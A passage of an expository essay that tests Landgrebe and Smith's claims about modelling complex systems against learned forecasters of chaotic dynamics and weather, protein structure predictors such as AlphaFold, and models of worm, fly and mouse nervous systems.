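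A language model that only reads text doesn't intervene, but the text includes reports by people who did. A sentence such as "we switched on the left light and the right one came on" lets the model observe the result of the writer's experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed that a system can also learn how to experiment without intervening during training. They trained agents only on records of an expert's interventions, and then let them act. The agents could run their own experiments to find causal links that had never appeared in their training, and use those links to reach a goal.

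Reading still leaves gaps where nobody did the experiment or nobody wrote down the result. Landgrebe and Smith raised a similar difficulty about conversation in 2019, arguing that nobody can fully derive from a dialogue's words alone what it leaves implicit. The two panels show that such a gap is possible in principle. No theorem establishes how much of what people leave unsaid in one conversation they spell out in another, because that is a fact about human writing.

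## Direct comparisons on chaotic systems and the weather

No theorem settles whether an optimiser can find a good model of a complex system, but researchers can test this by training a network on one and comparing it with the best equations. The weather is a fair test. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that mathematical models cannot capture the behaviour of complex systems, which they said include "all of inanimate nature". Yet meteorologists have good equations for the atmosphere, and they can soon check every forecast. Chaotic equations are an even cleaner test because researchers can calculate the right answer.

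### How fast errors grow

A small error in a chaotic system grows roughly exponentially until it is as large as the system's ordinary variation. The Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.718. For the double pendulum whose errors double every second, the Lyapunov time is 1.44 seconds, so the twenty seconds in which an error grew a millionfold are about 14 Lyapunov times.

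Even with the exact equations, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times. A forecast that eventually goes wrong may therefore still come from a very good model.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the best-known example in 1963, as a much simplified description of air that is warm below and cool above:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − 8z/3.

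Here x measures how fast the air circulates, and y and z describe differences in its temperature. Errors grow at a rate of 0.91 per unit of the system's own time, so the Lyapunov time is 1/0.91, or about 1.1 units.

### A forecast without the equations

Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, forecast the Lorenz system with reservoir computing, a method that leaves most of a network random. They solved its equations for 100 time units and recorded x, y and z every 0.02 units, which gave 5,000 examples. The network received these numbers but not the equations.

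The reservoir consisted of 300 units with fixed random connections, about six per unit. At each step, every unit added up the weighted values of its neighbours and of the input, then squeezed the total into the range from −1 to 1. Each unit's value depended on earlier values, so the state of the reservoir retained some information about the recent past.

Training changes only the 900 weights that turn the reservoir's 300 values into a prediction of the next x, y and z. Pathak and colleagues looked for the weights that gave the smallest squared error. Because each output is a weighted sum, a standard formula gives these weights directly, without the repeated small adjustments used to train the spam filter. To make a forecast, the team then stopped supplying data and fed each output back in as the next input.

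The method did use a little knowledge of the target. The Lorenz equations stay the same if x and y change sign and z does not, so the team squared half of the unit values before adding them up for z.

The forecast followed the true path for about seven time units, or a little over six Lyapunov times. The two paths then separated, but over 1,000 time units the relation between each peak of z and the next was still almost the same in the reservoir's output as in the true system. Errors inside the reservoir also grew at nearly the right rate, 0.90 per time unit. Pathak and colleagues call this long-run behaviour the system's "climate". The reservoir reproduced the climate even after its forecast had left the true path, much as a simulated hurricane can be realistic without matching any real one.

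This result depended on a setting the team had to choose. When they strengthened the reservoir's internal connections by about a fifth, the short-term forecast was still good, but the reservoir eventually settled into a repeating cycle with no chaos. Testing only short forecasts would have missed the problem. Pathak and colleagues say that such failures are usually obvious, and that comparing the reservoir's long-run averages with those of the training data can reveal them.

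They call their method "model-free" but also write that they "build a machine learning model" of a chaotic system. Both descriptions are accurate. Nobody gave the reservoir an equation for the chaotic system, so it is a counterexample to the first reading of the modelling premise. But the trained reservoir is itself a set of equations with 900 fitted numbers, as the second reading requires.

The method also works on larger systems. The state of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as flickering flame fronts, is a curve instead of three numbers. In 2018 Pathak's group divided the curve into stretches and gave each its own reservoir. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) used this approach with 64 reservoirs as a baseline. The baseline's forecasts were accurate for about seven Lyapunov times, compared with about nine for a newer method.

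Explicit equations can still help. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Chaotic Processes* (2018), the group combined a small reservoir with a deliberately inaccurate version of the same equation. The combination could forecast for much longer than either part alone. It worked for a significant time even when the equation was too inaccurate to be useful by itself, and adding the reservoir could still improve the forecast when the equation was the better of the two.

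### One forecaster for many systems

A reservoir learns one system at a time, but more recent forecasters train on a large collection of chaotic systems. They can then forecast a new system from a short record of its behaviour, with no further training. To keep the long-run behaviour accurate, *ChaosNexus* (2025) added a term to the training error that penalises forecasts with the wrong long-run distribution, and reported that this preserved the shape of the system's motion. An older kind of network, trained on the same collection, failed on the Lorenz system.

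Such forecasters can also miss a fundamental change in a system. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested two of them on a model of a food chain. PANDA, trained on chaotic systems, was accurate for several cycles before its forecast diverged from the model's path. Chronos-2, a general time-series forecaster, was less accurate even at the start. Neither could reliably predict the collapse of the food chain.

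In *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026), Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz simplified a leading forecaster, DynaMix, step by step until only two parameters remained. The reduced model still did nearly as well on chaotic, cyclic and real-world data. It is related to context parroting, a method that searches the record for the moment most like the present and repeats what came next as its forecast. This works because many chaotic systems keep returning close to earlier states.

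Landgrebe and Smith hold that complex systems lack the recurrent patterns a learner needs, and that any one of seven properties, including chaos, is enough to make a system complex. But chaotic systems can clearly have such patterns. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that the Lorenz equations never change and that nothing from outside disturbs the system they describe. That reply is harder to make about the atmosphere, because sunlight drives it, the oceans and land affect it, and its climate is warming.

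### How physics-based forecasting works

A physics-based weather forecast works like the pendulum program on a much larger scale. The program divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. Equations for the motion of air, the conservation of mass and the transfer of heat give how fast each quantity changes, and the program updates them all a few minutes at a time. It represents clouds and gusts smaller than a box with simplified formulas, whose coefficients meteorologists tune to observations, so even this explicit model is partly fitted.

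The program also needs a starting state, and no set of instruments measures the whole atmosphere. Meteorologists therefore use data assimilation, which corrects a recent short forecast with new observations. Suppose the forecast for one place is 20 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 21 °C with a typical error of half a degree. If each value is weighted by one over its squared error, the thermometer counts four times as much as the forecast, and the estimate is 20.8 °C. Where there are no instruments, the physics model supplies the values. The complete estimate is called an analysis.

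The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading system of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System, or IFS. For many years its main products were one especially detailed forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 predict rain, the estimated chance of rain is 30 per cent.

ECMWF has also applied one version of the IFS to decades of old observations. The result, ERA5, is a consistent hourly estimate of the state of the global atmosphere, and it has become the standard training data for machine-learning forecasters.

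### How a learned forecaster trains

Learned forecasters train by predicting each analysis of the atmosphere from earlier ones, as Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. A recent example is Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. It represents the atmosphere by 84 quantities at each of about a million points, about 87 million numbers in all. The network takes in two states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. The optimiser compares this prediction with the analysis for that time and adjusts the parameters. Many such systems train on the years 1979 to 2017, which contain about 57,000 six-hourly states.

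For a 15-day forecast, the trained network runs for 60 steps, using the output of each step as the input to the next, as the reservoir did. WeatherNext Cyclones also varies its parameters at random from step to step, so repeated runs give an ensemble of forecasts. The developers choose the quantities, the grid, the time step and the form of the network, but don't include any equations of motion.

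### The scores

Google DeepMind's GraphCast made learned forecasting famous in 2023. According to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the world's best operational system on 90 per cent of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at a certain height five days ahead. GenCast, which followed in December 2024, produces an ensemble of forecasts and beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 targets.

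ECMWF then adopted the method itself, putting its learned forecaster, AIFS, into operation beside the IFS in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS was up to 20 per cent better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. An ensemble version followed in July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than the IFS's for most quantities in the medium range. A second version of AIFS, introduced in May 2026, added waves and snow cover, and ECMWF found that it forecast both better than the newest IFS did.

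Tropical cyclones are a harder test because they are rare and small. Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 to 2025. Its five-day forecasts misplaced storms by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 335 for GenCast and 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind speeds more accurately than a specialised American physics model with a much finer grid.

The improvement was especially large for rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Meteorologists score these forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, false alarms and misses. The best earlier models scored just under 0.3, or about three correct predictions for every seven mistakes. WeatherNext Cyclones scored 0.5, or one correct prediction for every mistake.

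The US National Hurricane Center began using these forecasts in 2025. Its forecasters usually average several models, and adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the average would have reduced position errors by about 28 per cent. For wind speed the gain was only about 6 per cent, and at long range the average of the older models was better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone. Alet and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still contribute substantially there.

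Landgrebe and Smith's theory allows for such successes. In 2023 they called a weather forecast a "partial emulation" of the weather. *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, an account of their theory from the Swiss university USI, explains that models of complex systems can be detailed over a short period or general over a longer one. This is true, but it applies equally to the IFS, which uses the equations.

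The scores also count against B2, the premise that nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith define a model as adequate if it meets its requirements, and forecasters now rely on learned models for forecasts several days ahead. B2 is defensible only as a claim about the total behaviour of the atmosphere, which nobody has modelled and which the National Hurricane Center does not need to model.

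### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Averages over ordinary days say little about rare events, where an explicit model might matter most. To test this, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deleted storms from the past. They trained a learned forecaster called FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5 for the years 1979 to 2015:

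- the full data;
- the data without any moment at which sea-level pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the examples and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5;
- the data without a random quarter of the examples, but with all the strong cyclones;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

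They trained five networks on each version and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023. In this data, a Category 5 storm has a central pressure below about 970 hectopascals.

The networks from the first three versions were about equally good at ordinary weather and weaker storms. On the Category 5 storms, the networks that had trained on strong cyclones did fairly well, even with a quarter of the other data missing. Those that had never trained on a strong cyclone forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the forecast started from an already strong storm, they predicted it would weaken.

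In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones kept its pressure at 980 hectopascals or more, which would make it a moderate Category 3 storm. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecasts were unreliable.

However, the networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better. Those trained without the western Pacific's strong cyclones matched networks trained on all the data for three of the 13 test storms there, presumably because they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help in this way, although every version of the data contained many of them. These systems get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

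This is good evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's warning about distribution shift. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned to storms in a new place, but not to storms of a new strength. WeatherNext Cyclones does not contradict this result, because it trained on records of the strongest storms. Rare movements can also reduce accuracy. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), a learned forecaster called Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse when a storm turned suddenly.

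### Record-breaking heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at every case in 2020 in which a value in ERA5 broke the dataset's 1979 to 2017 record for that place and month. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, counting each place and time separately.

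In ordinary conditions, GraphCast and another learned forecaster, Fuxi, predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times. When temperatures broke records, HRES beat both of them and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues say the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They attribute HRES's advantage to its physical equations, which still apply in conditions nobody has observed.

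Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. GraphCast and the other learned models in that comparison were trained on squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30 per cent chance of 40 °C and a 70 per cent chance of 34 °C, the best forecast by squared error is 35.8 °C. That forecast falls short of a 38 °C record, even though the odds behind it are exactly right. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, either about 40 °C or about 34 °C, so it sometimes predicts a record.

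Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensemble forecasts for 2022. They scored the forecast probabilities of record heat with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). They also counted how many records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast |
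|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational version | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, but for heat, at least, these ensembles now seem to do better than the physics-based IFS ensemble. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 IFS forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

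The result depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. The scores in the table use ECMWF's operational analyses. These contain 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the IFS was better at forecasting records three days ahead, and the learned ensembles were better three and a half days ahead. Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. On these readings, the learned ensembles were 7 to 10 per cent better than the IFS three days ahead, and 16 to 19 per cent better three and a half days ahead. The learned ensembles missed about half of the station records, and the IFS missed more than 60 per cent.

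Their study covers one year and one quantity, and they say it does not rule out problems beyond the range of the training data. A local record is a milder test than Sun and colleagues' test. A temperature of 40 °C was new to London, but training data for the whole world contain many hotter days. The networks trained without strong cyclones had no example of one from anywhere. The two studies suggest that a learned model needs examples of the right kind of event, though not necessarily from the same place.

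### Borrowed physics

A defender of the modelling premise can point out that all these forecasters depend on an explicit model. ERA5 consists of short IFS forecasts corrected with observations. Most learned forecasters also take their starting state from a physics-based analysis. When ECMWF changed the IFS in May 2026, it also trained AIFS on analyses from the new version. According to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, some scores still fell, especially in the Arctic, but the adapted system did better than the old one would have with the new starting states.

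Learned forecasters also reproduce the faults in their training data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested several on 178 tropical cyclones. The best one predicted location better than the IFS ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But its peak winds were too weak, as they are in ERA5, whose coarse grid blurs the centre of a storm. Extra training on ECMWF's more detailed operational analyses had not removed the bias.

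Alet and colleagues largely overcame this problem by also training the network on expert records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. These records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the analyses, but the network learned from them to predict wind speeds that its coarse picture of the atmosphere could not show directly.

Although learned forecasters borrow from the IFS, they have lower errors than it on most measures, so they are not merely copying it. They can improve on it because observations keep correcting the analyses they train on. When the IFS regularly predicts too little warming in some situation, the next analysis is warmer than the forecast, and a network trained on the sequence of analyses can learn the difference.

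Some systems avoid part of this dependence. Aardvark Weather, which a team led by Cambridge researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, starts its forecasts from raw observations from satellites, ships, balloons and weather stations rather than from a physics-based analysis. Its global forecasts beat those of an American physics-based system on several quantities. However, its developers used ERA5 to train it, so its training still depended on an explicit model.

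ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP goes further, because its developers trained it only on observations. In 2024 they reported useful forecasts up to five days ahead. This is the clearest weather counterexample to the first reading, since no equations for the atmosphere enter its training data or its starting state. Wessel and colleagues say that forecasting directly from observations is only now emerging, and Alet and colleagues say that earlier systems of this kind had not matched the best operational forecasts of tropical cyclones.

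The strongest results therefore come from the weather, which people already understood well enough to reconstruct hour by hour over several decades. Nobody can produce a similar record of a human brain, so anyone trying to learn a model of a brain has to use much less complete data.

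## Direct comparisons in biology: protein structure and nervous systems

Biologists have excellent data on the shapes of proteins but very incomplete data on what brains do. Landgrebe and Smith say engineers would have to emulate the human nervous system to build an AGI, and that they never will. For both proteins and brains, researchers have built explicit models from descriptions of the parts and, more recently, trained neural networks on measurements of the whole.

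### Simulating the forces

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty kinds. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that structures were known for about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

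Physicists have an explicit model of folding. A protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, a quantity that reflects both the forces between atoms and their random motion. A molecular dynamics program contains formulas for these forces, called a force field, which for example model chemical bonds as springs and include the attraction between opposite electric charges. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves all the atoms slightly and repeats, much like the pendulum program.

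Each step can cover only about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Even the fastest proteins take microseconds to fold, and simulating one microsecond requires 500 million steps. According to *When fast is better*, Yong Duan and Peter Kollman ran the first simulation of this kind to cover a full microsecond. Their small protein collapsed into a compact form and began to coil, but did not finish folding. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research reported that twelve small proteins had repeatedly folded into nearly the right shapes in simulations on a supercomputer it had designed for the purpose. The largest had 80 amino acids, whereas many proteins have several hundred.

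Accuracy is a difficulty as well as speed. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* explains that the folded and unfolded states of many proteins differ little in free energy, so a small error in the force field can make the wrong shape the most stable one in a simulation.

The program Rosetta reduces computation by searching for a shape that scores well on a hand-designed energy function instead of simulating the protein's motion. But it cannot try every shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. For most proteins, then, the explicit model was sound in principle but too slow or too inexact to find the shape.

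### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for related sequences from other organisms. Suppose position 12 of a protein usually has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, but in some species both charges are reversed. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would have weakened the attraction until a change at the other restored it.

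The network stores its intermediate results in two tables, one with a row for each related sequence and one with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. Forty-eight successive blocks update both tables, using each to update the other. Some updates involve three positions at a time, because distances in space constrain one another. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C are at most 11 apart.

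The last part of the network treats the amino acids as unconnected pieces that all start at the same point, then moves and rotates them to form a structure. The network runs several times, taking its previous results as input.

During training, the optimiser adjusted the parameters to bring predicted structures closer to measured ones. The team also ran a trained network on about 350,000 sequences and added the high-confidence predictions to the training data for the final version.

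In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms. The leading rivals also relied on related sequences and machine learning, so the result does not compare learning with pure physics.

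The designers of AlphaFold 2 built some knowledge of proteins into the network, such as the geometry of the backbone. But they did not write a formula for deriving a protein's shape from its sequence, and the network did not calculate the forces between atoms. The system applied a force field only at the end, to correct impossible bond lengths and angles, and Jumper and colleagues found that this correction did not make the predictions more accurate. AlphaFold 2 is therefore another counterexample to the first reading of the modelling premise, and a clearer one than most machine-learning weather models, which train on the output of a physics-based program. Three-quarters of the final version's training examples were predictions from an earlier version, but that earlier version had learned from laboratory measurements.

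It still needs the right data, and its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. General-purpose AI agents that write their own code have a similar weakness. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that they predict structures reasonably well when they can consult databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately when they cannot.

### What was still unsolved in 2026

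*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2024 contest. Predictions for single proteins had hardly improved since 2022, because most already matched the measured structures about as closely as measurement error allows. Predictions for groups of proteins that bind together were good but could still improve.

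For RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, learned methods were no better than traditional ones, and both did very badly unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is most likely because laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. The best RNA team combined a traditional method with a learned one. Another team did unusually well on antibodies by combining AlphaFold with a physics-based program that fits molecules together.

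Newer systems have extended the range of predictions. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, which the American institute Biohub used to predict 1.1 billion structures. Biohub reports that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on groups of interacting proteins. The biologist Martin Steinegger wanted to know how well it would do on proteins very different from known ones, a weakness of the first ESMFold. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Tianjin took several first places at the 2026 contest with a system that runs several prediction programs and selects the best result.

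By then Google DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team, as Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. He told Randolph that several related problems remain unsolved. For example, many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes.

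### The shape and the folding

Predicting a protein's final shape is also different from predicting how it folds into that shape. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested whether eight prediction programs had captured the folding process. They collected 170 proteins whose folding other researchers had studied in the laboratory, of which 90 fold in a single step and 80 pass through an intermediate form.

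Prediction programs improve a structure in stages, so Outeiral and colleagues recorded the stages and checked whether they matched the number of steps in which each protein actually folds. RoseTTAFold, one of the best programs, classified about 61 per cent of the proteins correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. AlphaFold 2 scored about the same, though from only one run per protein. A simple rule based only on chain length classified about 66 per cent correctly. For proteins that fold in one step, most of the programs' stages were also unrelated to how fast the protein folds.

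This is a limitation for anyone studying diseases in which folding goes wrong, but the programs' developers had trained them to predict shapes. In Rapaport's terms, AlphaFold 2 simulates folding without emulating it, because it reaches nearly the same result by a different method. A program can therefore reproduce the outcome of a complicated natural process without a good model of the process.

### Whether the networks learned physics

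A network could predict protein shapes by matching new sequences to familiar ones, or by learning more generally which shapes are stable. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 had learned an approximate energy function. On this view, it uses related sequences to find roughly the right shape, then uses the learned function to refine it.

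To test this, they gave AlphaFold 2 one protein's sequence, without the related sequences, and a candidate shape that might be nearly right or badly wrong. They removed any details of the candidate that could reveal the sequence it came from. They then scored the candidate by combining the network's confidence in its output with how closely that output resembled the candidate. If the network had learned which shapes suit which sequences, better candidates should score higher.

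They did, for 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidates. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the candidates' true quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, without related sequences | 0.925 |
| DeepAccNet, a network trained to judge structures | 0.831 |
| Rosetta's hand-designed energy function | 0.760 |

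AlphaFold 2 predicted the same proteins badly when it was given neither related sequences nor a candidate shape, so it could recognise a good shape that it could not find by itself. It also ranked candidates better than every method entered in that task at the 2020 contest, on proteins that were not in its training data. However, Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function that is best near the true shape, so their result does not show that the network calculates physical energies.

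Later experiments on a different task were less encouraging. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems predict how a protein and a small molecule, such as a drug, fit together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics…*, altered the places where the small molecules bind. One of their examples was ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, in a protein called CDK2. The team changed every amino acid that touches ATP in three ways:

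- to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what held ATP in place;
- to phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and leave no room for ATP;
- to amino acids with very different properties from the originals.

All four systems tested left ATP in essentially the same position after the first change. After the second, some moved it, but all still favoured the old pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP had been in the training data, but three of the four systems made the same mistake with another protein that was not in that data.

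Masters and colleagues then repeated the changes on 285 protein complexes with AlphaFold 3. For each change, more than half of the small molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position in its predictions. The expected answers came from physical reasoning rather than laboratory measurements of the altered proteins, so a few molecules might really stay in place. But it is hard to believe that half of them would, especially when the pocket is full.

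*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found a related weakness in such systems, whose accuracy depends strongly on how similar a test case is to their training data. The two sets of experiments are compatible. AlphaFold 2 learned regularities that agree with physics for proteins like those that evolution has produced, many of which laboratories have measured. There are few natural examples of a binding site in which every amino acid has changed while the rest of the protein has stayed the same. A force field would still apply to such a protein, just as the equations of motion apply to a storm stronger than any on record.

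### Models built from wiring diagrams

For nervous systems, the closest equivalent to simulating atomic forces is to map the neurons and their connections and write an equation for each neuron. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a natural place to start because it has only 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published an almost complete diagram of their connections in 1986.

The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or, in many cases, whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues measured these effects directly by using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recording how the others responded. Their measurements covered 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release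 molecules called neuropeptides, which can reach other neurons without a wired connection. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

Modellers can get further by fitting what the diagram leaves out to data. In 2024 a team in Beijing published BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body in simulated fluid. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. The team had to adjust the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms, so the model is partly learned. It covers only a small part of what worms do.

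The fruit fly has far more neurons, yet a very simple model of its brain has made some good predictions. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) took the connections of more than 125,000 neurons from a wiring diagram and gave every neuron the same equation. Each neuron's voltage rises or falls with the signals it receives and drifts back to a resting level without them. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

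When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding. The model predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. The model worked even though its equation ignores some differences between real neurons. It also left out neuropeptides, direct electrical connections between neurons and the activity of a brain at rest, so it could not represent the difference between a hungry fly and a full one.

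Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of 64 types of neuron from the fly's visual system, connected according to a wiring diagram. They left the neurons' unknown properties as parameters, which an optimiser adjusted until the network could detect motion in videos. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, but the trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The wiring and a guess about the circuit's function were together enough to recover much of how it works.

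Each of these is a partial model, which Landgrebe and Smith allow for. The worm results support them in one respect, because even a complete list of neurons and connections left out influences that mattered. The fly results count against the idea that any omission makes a model fail.

### A learned model of mouse vision

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, started from recordings of brain activity rather than a wiring diagram. They showed videos to mice and recorded neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes what the eyes see. The mice's heads were fixed, but they could run on a treadmill. The main training data consisted of more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice.

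The network takes in the video and the mouse's gaze direction, running speed and pupil size. A large shared core turns these into features. For each neuron, a much smaller part then predicts that neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one place in the picture. The optimiser sets all the parameters by comparing predicted with recorded activity.

The same neuron responds differently each time a mouse sees the same video, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by an estimate of the best correlation any model could achieve. If a model reaches 0.39 where a perfect one would reach 0.60, its score is 0.65.

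They then tested whether the core would transfer to mice it had not trained on, by keeping its parameters fixed and fitting only the smaller parts to each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of recordings per mouse, the median score on new videos passed 0.65 for all four mice. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of recordings. A score of 0.65 means that the model accounts for about 42 per cent (0.65²) of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

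The harder test used images unlike any in the training videos, including moving dots, flashing spots and drifting stripes. With 16 minutes of data from a new mouse watching ordinary video, the model's median score for drifting stripes was above 0.55. The model also estimated the edge angle to which each neuron responds most strongly. For the 11 per cent of neurons most selective for angle, its estimate typically differed from the measured angle by 4 degrees.

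The team applied the same method to another mouse and used each neuron's fitted weights to predict which of four visual areas it belonged to. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, although the training had included no anatomical data.

Landgrebe and Smith would certainly call this part of a mammal's brain complex, yet an optimiser can find regularities in it from about fifteen hours of recordings. Those regularities hold in other animals and for some new kinds of input. This contradicts any version of B2 on which complex systems have no stable patterns to learn.

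The model still falls well short of a working brain. Its 66,000 neurons are about a thousandth of those in a mouse's brain, and the microscope sampled most of them only about six times a second, too slowly to record the timing of individual impulses. Running speed and pupil size are inputs to the model, so it does not predict what the mouse will do. It has no goals or memories of its own, and Wang and colleagues did not test learning or decisions. They acknowledge that the model covers only parts of the visual system while the mouse watches passively.

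Researchers cannot simply join many such models to make a complete artificial mouse brain. A model that predicts neural activity from a video can rely on the real animal to keep behaving like a mouse. An artificial brain would have to generate its own activity from moment to moment, and its errors would affect everything it did next, as they do in a long weather forecast. Nobody has tested whether it would still behave like a mouse, even if not like the original one.

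### What copying a brain would take

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in enough detail to build a program that behaves as that brain would. In a 2008 report, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this would require a record of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how the state of each part changes over time, but not an understanding of the brain as a whole.

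This is the only route to AGI that clearly needs a model of the brain. The rules would have to be equations of some kind, though an optimiser might fit many of them. The worm shows that the record would have to include more than wiring, and the wiring alone is enormous. The project that supplied the anatomical data for Wang and colleagues reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with some 500 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger. Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism is most convincing here, at least about the near future.

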